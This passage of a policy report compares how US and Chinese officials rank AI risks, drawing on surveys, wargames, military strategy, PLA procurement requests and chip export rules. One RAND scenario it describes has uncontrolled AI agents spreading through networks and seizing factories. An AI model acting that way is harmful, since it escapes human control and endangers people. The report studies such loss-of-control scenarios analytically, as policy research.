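The rows can't be ranked because each uses a different kind of question. For instance, the 72 percent for misuse and the 54 percent for escalation don't show that respondents care more about misuse. The survey also provides very little evidence of how they weigh economic growth against security, since no question made them choose between the two.

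### How far the survey can be trusted

IST used a convenience sample, recruited through its professional contacts and participants' referrals. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They were therefore people in national security who already thought about AI and were willing to spend up to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. Randomly selected senior officials would probably expect AGI later, and more of them would have no opinion.

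The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, supported the survey and was a partner in it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the answers. The partnership is more likely to have affected the choice of questions. At the project's launch, IST's *AI Risk Barometer* page already listed a "catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" and policymakers' appetite for risk among the topics. The survey then asked respondents how much catastrophic risk they would accept for AI leadership. None of the published results comes from the opposite question, how much of America's lead over China they would give up to make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who is most concerned about China would have found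 that question easier to answer.

Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, so researchers usually shuffle them. The fixed order is unlikely to explain all of misuse's 21-point lead over disinformation, but it could easily explain a gap of a few points, including the slight lean towards caution.

Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published its account of the break-in on July 21, six days after the last answers came in. The survey may therefore have measured worry about misuse at a high point and worry about misalignment before the event that increased it most. Only asking the same questions again could confirm this. Until then, the 33 percent is best read as a figure from before the break-in became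 public.

Despite these problems, the survey shows that belief in AGI within a decade and serious worry about losing control of AI are common among Americans who have worked on both AI and national security. It can't show how common these views are among current decision makers.

### No counterpart in China

No public survey of Chinese officials on these questions seems to exist. The Party may well poll its own members, but outsiders would not see the results. A foreign think tank would also struggle to repeat IST's method in Beijing, because recruiting through professional contacts relies on serving officials expecting no consequences for telling a researcher that their government is unprepared.

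The nearest published substitute is a survey of students, now old. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report answers collected in April 2024 from 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to its current students, and paid 3 to 20 yuan per response.

The students were optimistic about AI. Eighty percent agreed that it would do more good than harm, and 7 percent disagreed. Only 17 percent thought AI could threaten the human race, while 64 percent thought it could not. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Forty-three percent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, and 35 percent supported one.

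Still, about 85 percent of respondents said that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61 percent rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. These were the two most political questions, and on both the majority answer agreed with official policy. Corvino and Li point out that respondents had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, so some may have given the answer they thought was safe. That may not be the whole explanation, since an American poll in 2022 found almost as much support for regulation.

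When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, 27 percent put surveillance and loss of privacy first, the largest share for any risk. Existential risk came second. Most students did not believe that AI would endanger humanity, but those who did seem to have ranked that danger first. Averages hide such a minority, which could matter a lot if some of its members later worked in a relevant ministry.

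The students' 17 percent and the 26 percent of IST's respondents who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe don't show that Americans are more worried. The students said whether they agreed with a statement, whereas the Americans estimated a probability. The Americans were mid-career professionals in 2026, while most of the students were too young to have leadership experience, and any who reach the Politburo will need decades to get there. The student survey also had no questions about military advantage, which matters a great deal to the people who govern China.

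A Chinese survey of people closer to the technology has similar limits. Corvino and Li describe a 2023 report from the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term covering everything from human-level systems to superintelligence. Three quarters thought it was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. They answered before DeepSeek became well known, and AI researchers everywhere have had reason to revise their forecasts since then.

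Interviews with Chinese researchers are more recent. The American visitors to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 spoke with lab leaders and safety researchers, and CSET published a long conversation with Song-Chun Zhu in January 2025. Interviewers can ask what a person means by AGI and follow up on a vague answer, which no questionnaire does well. But the people willing to talk to foreigners are a self-selected group with their own interests. Zhu's institute, for example, presumably competes for talent and state support with the companies whose talk of AGI he dismisses.

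Interviewers also form different impressions depending on whom they meet, as Graylin and Triolo did in Shanghai. A researcher's report that a regulator seems worried about political content is one person's guess about what another thinks. Prepared texts, which are hard to interpret, remain the main evidence of what Chinese officials think.

### A crisis near Taiwan with an AI weapon

In a survey, people say what they think when nothing is at stake. In a wargame, they face a simulated crisis with limited options, and researchers record what they choose. If the researchers also randomly assign groups to different versions of the crisis, the game becomes an experiment, and they can attribute differences in the choices to what they varied.

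Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a crisis game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence agencies or universities. Their nationalities varied, but the American perspective was overrepresented. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

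The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended a response and decided how far the navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and separately varied how well the crew was trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and the others faced one that wanted to keep the status quo.

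China's posture affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect. Taken at face value, these results mean that experts under pressure responded to the rival and paid little attention to whether their own AI worked.

That reading is too strong, because teams made the decisions, not the 214 individuals. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each comparison was between two groups of about 24 teams. With groups that small, a shift from 40 to 60 percent of teams choosing an action would usually not be statistically significant. Some players may also have distrusted the weapon in every version, in which case a better accuracy figure would not have changed their advice.

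The game also gave players part of the ranking of priorities that a researcher would want to measure. The president's instructions put protecting the lives of American service members first, limiting damage to the carrier group second and avoiding escalation third. In the second move, 94 percent of the teams that had started with aggressive steps took them again, and 65 percent of those that had started with steps to calm the crisis also took aggressive steps. These choices may reflect the instructions and the scripted misfire as much as the players' own views. The weapon was also a narrow system aboard a ship, so the result has little bearing on AGI.

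Lamparth and colleagues mainly tested whether language models would play like the experts, using three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) to simulate whole teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the humans did, and GPT-3.5 matched the humans on more than half. But the simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and their backgrounds made no difference. Teams described as strict pacifists chose much the same actions as teams described as aggressive sociopaths.

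This result weakens the case for using language models to simulate Chinese officials. A model that doesn't distinguish a pacifist from a sociopath is unlikely to capture the difference between the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The models tested are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better, but checking them would require answers from real Chinese officials, which researchers lack.

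### RAND's exercises on the day after AGI

RAND, an American research organisation that has run wargames for decades, has designed a series of exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. Girven, one of the researchers involved, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Each run takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players. The players usually act as the principals committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, with a RAND facilitator as national security adviser. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

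Everyone in a given scenario gets more or less the same story, so these exercises are not experiments. RAND's analysts work from notes of the discussion to find out what plans and capabilities the government lacks. The exercises also reveal something about priorities, but only as a by-product.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the most useful scenario for comparing concerns. In six runs, intelligence agencies first told players that the Chinese Communist Party had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed it had just passed the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

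Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

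This is direct evidence that rankings affect policy advice, at least in a simulated meeting. Players with the same information drew opposite conclusions about China, though Predd and colleagues don't say how many took each side. Some players may have started with a policy they liked and then stressed whichever danger supported it.

The scenario assumes a Chinese crash programme, which most of the China specialists who have looked for one doubt exists. The exercise therefore shows how American officials might react to an intelligence report of such a programme, but not whether they believe there is one. The players' advice would presumably have been the same if the report had been wrong, though they did want to question it. Predd and colleagues report that the players had to judge whether the 12-month timetable was technically credible, and that they wanted the government to be able to assess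 quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

A second scenario dealt with loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

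In every run, players wanted to know who was behind the attack, and especially whether China was involved, because almost every other decision depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and talked about moving first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, since a government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help.

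So the same deaths could lead to a confrontation with China or to emergency cooperation, depending on whether officials attributed the attack to a rival, misuse or misalignment. Mistaking the cause is therefore very dangerous. Players also said they would respond more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. Some measures made sense whatever the cause, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

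The briefing may have contributed to the players' focus on China. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government considers military options against "implicated state actors", so players did not need to think of a hostile state themselves. But the summary also mentions shutting down systems to contain AI agents, and the question about China still shaped the discussion. After learning the truth, players asked what the AI might want and how anyone could communicate with it. Many had already said that an effective response to a rogue AI on this scale might be nearly impossible.

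In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, which covers a RAND scenario on misuse, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence work among the capabilities that the scenario suggested were needed. Governments already do most of this work against disease and proliferation, whereas they had no comparable existing response to anything in the rogue AI scenario.

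The players in these exercises were a mixed group. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 participants in the rogue AI scenario were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single current or former official among 12 players. Another had 11 players, all officials, including three who had served at the most senior level. RAND did not publish that group's decisions separately, but the question of who was behind the attack, and whether it was China, came up there too.

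## Military strategies and purchasing records

Armed forces' orders and purchase requests record which uses of AI they are willing to pay for, whereas RAND's players commanded imaginary forces and spent no money. The main readers of a purchase request are suppliers, so an officer who wants software that finds submarines has to describe it fairly exactly or risk getting something else. This makes procurement better evidence of priorities than most speeches.

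Procurement records can still mislead. Outsiders do not see secret contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive work. A published request may never lead to a working product. Some bidders falsify their papers, an offence that *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes as common. In February 2026, for example, the PLA's procurement platform announced a one-year ban on a 266-person IT firm for doing so. Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI, which is hard when a request mentions only "algorithms" or "big data".

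The best public evidence on the US comes from strategies and orders that set out what officials should buy and on what terms, while the best on China comes from thousands of small purchase requests. This difference limits how far the two countries can be compared.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memo on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

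Hegseth did not define alignment. In a memo about AI models, "imperfect alignment" most naturally means misalignment, but he may have meant something looser, such as models that do not quite suit military work. Either way, he conceded a risk and ranked it second, much as the hypothetical deputy minister would. Official texts rarely provide such rankings. The sentence doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

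The orders in the memo are stronger evidence, because people have to carry them out. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast adoption, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He asked for regular figures on how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for their missions. The unclassified text includes no request for figures on malfunctions.

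He wanted results first from seven "pace-setting projects". One would build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third would give leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. A classified annex lists further projects.

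Staffing is another sign of priorities. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a review of how the Pentagon applies its 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. It had filled three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

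The GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, so ten answers cannot show how common these gaps are. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps. The seven empty posts are stronger evidence, because the department was using special pay authorities to hire AI talent.

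### How much autonomy the Pentagon expects

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to ones in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

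The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two accounts are compatible because the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Reading only one of them would give a very different idea of American policy.

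The existing policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this allows a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates without manual control. New autonomous weapons normally need senior approval before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days.

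The department is also reorganising around such weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) gives the target date as October 1, 2027. The law firm notes that the command is still a concept and that Congress may need to grant the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. The planning office can already recommend where money for autonomy should go. By December 2, the project's leaders had issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

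### The quarrel with Anthropic and the June memorandum

In his January strategy, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In February the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic over contract terms.

Anthropic supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about surveillance.

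The quarrel is good evidence that the Pentagon ranks freedom of use highly, because it was using the supplier's tools and stood to lose from falling out with it. The quarrel is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon wanted to field fully autonomous weapons immediately. A general with no such plan might still object to a company deciding the question for him. Anthropic's reported position also does not show that it opposes such weapons in principle, since Amodei argued that the technology was not ready.

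On June 5 Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), a national security memorandum that appears to draw on the episode. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. According to a Fudan University analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, linked the clause on disabling systems directly to the Anthropic dispute.

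The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance activities. The Pentagon's contract language is similar. Both make existing law the limit, so neither addresses a supplier's concern that the law itself allows too much.

The memorandum comes closer to addressing misalignment than anything in Hegseth's strategy. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that the system pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must give priority to research on both. These definitions would suit a paper on AI alignment, but the stated purpose of the research is to fulfil "mission requirements", and the memorandum never mentions AGI or a system resisting correction.

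The paragraph on control therefore covers both the worry that an AI system will not do what the military wants and the worry that its supplier will switch it off. Xi Jinping also uses "controllable" to cover both worries, but he is concerned about foreign suppliers, while the White House is concerned about American ones as well.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The White House wants both faster adoption and respect for the chain of command, but until the Pentagon publishes an update, we don't know how a conflict between the two would be settled in a particular weapon.

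### A committee on AGI that Congress wanted

Congress wrote the only American military text covered here that deals with AGI at length. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other named members are deputy heads of the services or under secretaries.

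The committee has to do the following:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's leading models to chips designed to work like brains
- assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI
- study how commanders can keep oversight, and whether humans can override the AI
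- propose defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

The list covers military advantage and geopolitical risk, and its item on overriding AI is relevant to misalignment. It doesn't directly cover AI improving itself. The section also doesn't define AGI, so the committee can choose a definition that makes AGI look near or remote. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

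As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so the committee may have been meeting quietly. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, required only quarterly meetings, and will dissolve it at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy principals will delegate the work and treat the report as a formality.

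The section is good evidence that some people in Congress want the Pentagon to plan for AGI, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon already does. The committee's report will be a better test of whether it does. The report is due on January 31, 2027, and must include a public version.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The three CSET researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select the requests from a larger collection. The model also translated them and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

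This report focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. It leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and chips to later work. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so they look like trials.

Many requests are for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander should do. One system would display major world events and predict how they might develop. Others would forecast social unrest or help to allocate resources. Probasco and colleagues think such tools appeal to the PLA partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Chinese planners may therefore welcome the displacement of human judgement that critics of military AI in Washington worry about.

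The PLA also wants help finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Most of the targeting requests are for locating, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few are for assessing damage after a strike. Requests to detect submarines and ships stand out, as do some to determine satellites' orbits. The researchers see these requests as an effort to counter American strengths, which fits China's likely needs in a war over Taiwan. One request was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft or drones over distances of more than 200 miles.

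Some requests have little to do with fighting the United States. The PLA asked for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, and for software that checks phones for signs of gambling. It wanted more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones for one base security system. Another deepfake system would have collected material in at least ten languages and swapped faces in videos. Most governments would call this misuse if they were the target. None of the six concerns is a good fit for a military that wants to watch its own soldiers or population.

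### How far to trust the wish list

The dataset defines AI broadly, to include data collection, processing and labelling, and hardware that "may" enable AI. The researchers say they erred on the side of inclusion for space and cyber requests. An "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics, and few requests for running networks explicitly mention AI techniques. The figure of 9,000 therefore shows how much the PLA buys in AI and related areas, but would overstate the number of AI systems it wants.

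Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, because many cover several tasks or give too little detail. They report an emphasis on submarines based on their reading of the requests, not on a measured share. Other researchers would struggle to check this judgement, since the requests are no longer online and the report does not cite individual documents. A list of requests also can't show what the PLA gave up to pay for an item. Probasco and colleagues make no claim about which requests produced a working system.

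No request they describe mentions AGI or loss of control, but this is weak evidence about what the PLA thinks of either. A three-month contract for sonar software is unlikely to mention plans for AGI, and buyers tend to describe the product they want, not their fears about it. A secret programme would not appear in the dataset.

The requests are better evidence for a narrower claim, that the PLA wants to use AI that already exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is actively adopting commercial language models. Some requests in CSET's dataset name DeepSeek. Hegseth similarly wants new commercial models in service within 30 days.

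### What PLA writers expect and doubt

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three stages. The PLA first added machinery, then networks and information systems, and is now adding AI, a stage it calls "intelligentization". The aim is to paralyse an enemy by finding and striking the weak points in its command, sensors and communications. Decision support and sensor software serve that aim directly, so the purchase requests are consistent with the doctrine.

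An earlier CSET study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare found that China's leaders believe AI will be central to future wars, but that its defence experts see technical obstacles. These experts may exaggerate the obstacles to win funding for their field. But their caution is consistent with the small budgets in the PLA's purchasing records, which Probasco and colleagues suggest may mean that the PLA expects little from any one project.

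Doubting that an AI system will work is different from fearing that it will pursue its own goals. An officer who thinks a model will misread sonar data is worried about reliability, which more data might improve. Rong and Hu raise the second concern when they ask about controlling a powerful AGI, but nothing in the purchase requests suggests that this concern has affected what the PLA buys.

### The two militaries on the same questions

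| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed | Top priority in Hegseth's strategy | A main aim of requests for decision support and data fusion |
| Targeting | AI agents up to the strike itself; doctrine expects AI to initiate actions | Mostly finding, identifying and tracking targets |
| Autonomy | Allowed after review; a separate command planned | Requests to coordinate drones and other autonomous systems; CSET left most vehicle requests for later |
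| Nuclear command | Absent from the strategy, the June memorandum and Section 1535 | Absent from the requests CSET describes |
| AGI | Absent from the strategy and the memorandum; central to Section 1535 | Absent from the requests CSET describes; discussed by Rong and Hu |
| Loss of control | "Imperfect alignment" ranked below delay; control required in June | Absent from the requests CSET describes; raised by Rong and Hu |

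The two militaries look most alike on decision speed. The American documents seem to go further on targeting and autonomy, but this may be because American doctrine describes future wars, while the Chinese purchase requests describe software the PLA wants soon. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a wider analysis by the same CSET researchers, lists unmanned combat vehicles among the systems the PLA is testing. The rows on AGI and loss of control also compare different kinds of document, since a Chinese counterpart to Hegseth's memo would probably be secret. It would be fairer to compare the Chinese purchase requests with American ones, sorted by CSET's rules.

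Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A bill in the U.S. Congress would define the term to include weapons that a person can override, if they can choose and attack targets without further human input. Many systems "with human monitoring" would therefore count as autonomous.

The lack of references to nuclear command shows very little. Neither government would discuss it in a public purchase request, and both had already accepted in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a view most American practitioners share.

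### What each military knows about the other

Much of the publicly available American analysis of Chinese military AI draws on the PLA's own published material. CSET relied on purchase requests, translated doctrine and the Pentagon's annual reports on China. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but poor evidence of what it has or of how much autonomy Chinese commanders would give an AI system. On autonomy, for example, a request for targeting software need not specify who approves a strike.

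Even so, the June memorandum says America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House may have secret evidence for this, but the memorandum gives none, and the purchasing requests CSET studied could not establish it. The memorandum also makes collecting and analysing foreign AI an intelligence priority, which suggests that officials would like to know more. The claim matters because the April targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason the United States may need fully autonomous systems. If the Pentagon overestimates how much the PLA has automated, it could adopt such systems to match automation the PLA does not have.

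China has far more public American material to work with. The Fudan analysis of the June memorandum used the White House text and comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, including those of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Fudan is a civilian university, so its reading is not the PLA's. But the PLA has shown an interest in the same kind of source by requesting AI that can gather and translate English-language material and summarise foreign policy changes, laboratory research and think tank reports.

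These sources can also mislead, because American officials and experts often write to persuade Congress or to criticise a rival office. A Chinese analyst who gave most weight to Hegseth's January memo would conclude that the Pentagon had put speed ahead of control, while one who believed the Pentagon's statement to Bloomberg would conclude that humans approve every strike. If the PLA came to rely on AI summaries of such texts, its commanders might not notice the conflict. Probasco and colleagues therefore conclude that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals in a crisis when software processes them before most people read them.

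## Civilian spending, chip controls and safety institutions

We learn most about officials' priorities from policy choices that force them to give up some of one goal to get more of another. Economists use the same reasoning to infer what shoppers want from what they buy at given prices, and call the result revealed preference.

The inference is weaker for governments. Officials act on what they expect to happen as well as what they want, so two officials with the same priorities can choose opposite policies. The final decision may also be a compromise that no department would have chosen alone.

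American sales of AI chips to China come closest to a clean test of how American decision makers view advanced AI. The sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese firms using American technology, but they also give Chinese developers more computing power to train models. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to get it would win the rivalry, would refuse to sell, while one that put market share first would sell as many chips as it could.

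### From refusal to case-by-case sales

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. In 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more equipment and software. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026) that the first Trump administration had mainly asked who might obtain a technology, whereas Biden's officials asked what determined the upper limit of China's capability. Biden's officials might have acted this way because they thought frontier AI could be decisive, or only because they wanted to keep good chips from the PLA.

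In 2025, Trump's second administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit the earlier export limits, then let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. On December 8 of that year, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on January 15. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It had presumed that it would deny licences for such chips, and would now judge each application separately if the exporter met these conditions:

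- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The exports could not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

Officials gave several reasons for the change. According to the rule, the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". In the bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump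 talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

The design of the rule fits the taxpayer motive well. Chips sent to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. The testing requirement is a reasonable security check, but it also brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them.

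### A quarter of the chips requested

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing data. As of May 11, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they had requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

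Tencent was the only approved buyer on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military when Commerce approved its licence. It was cleared to buy 150,000 chips, 17 percent of the total approved. Critics stressed that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for listed companies, which is true of the current list. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list in June, after the approvals (the Pentagon had added them briefly in February and then withdrawn the list). Tencent's licence is therefore better evidence than the 30 percent figure that Commerce did not treat a link to the Chinese military as a reason to refuse.

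Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Nvidia passed Commerce's draft licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants.

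### Why several motives still fit

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports two opposing views of how these sales affect China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban would push China to build up that industry, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that sales would boost it. Both men have a commercial interest in their positions, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But because they disagree about what effect the sales would have, an official who cared only about staying ahead of China could side with either of them. A decision to allow sales therefore does not show that the official ranked profit above the rivalry.

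The table compares the main possible motives with the record up to November 2026.

| Possible motive | What it explains | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and jobs | The 25 percent charge; Trump's stated reasons | Approving only a quarter of the chips requested |
| Keeping China dependent on American chips | Selling older chips while restricting the machines that make them | The small amount approved for Alibaba |
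| Keeping a lead in computing power | The cap on shipments; American orders first; no sales of the newest chips | Selling any H200s at all |
| Better relations with Beijing | Trump's change of course after he met Xi in 2025 | A new restriction just before another meeting with Xi |
| Nvidia's lobbying | Months of pressure before the December decision | Continued limits on Nvidia's best products |

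The record counts against both extreme positions. Officials would hardly have approved nearly 880,000 chips if they were sure that AGI was close and that computing power would decide who got it, and they would have approved far more if they cared only about market share. They could still have believed in AGI and approved the sales if they thought the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, was too old to matter. None of the reasons they gave was about loss of control.

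### The rule on renting chips

On November 16, 2026, Commerce closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. It equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Months earlier, the department had licensed 75,000 chips for Alibaba.

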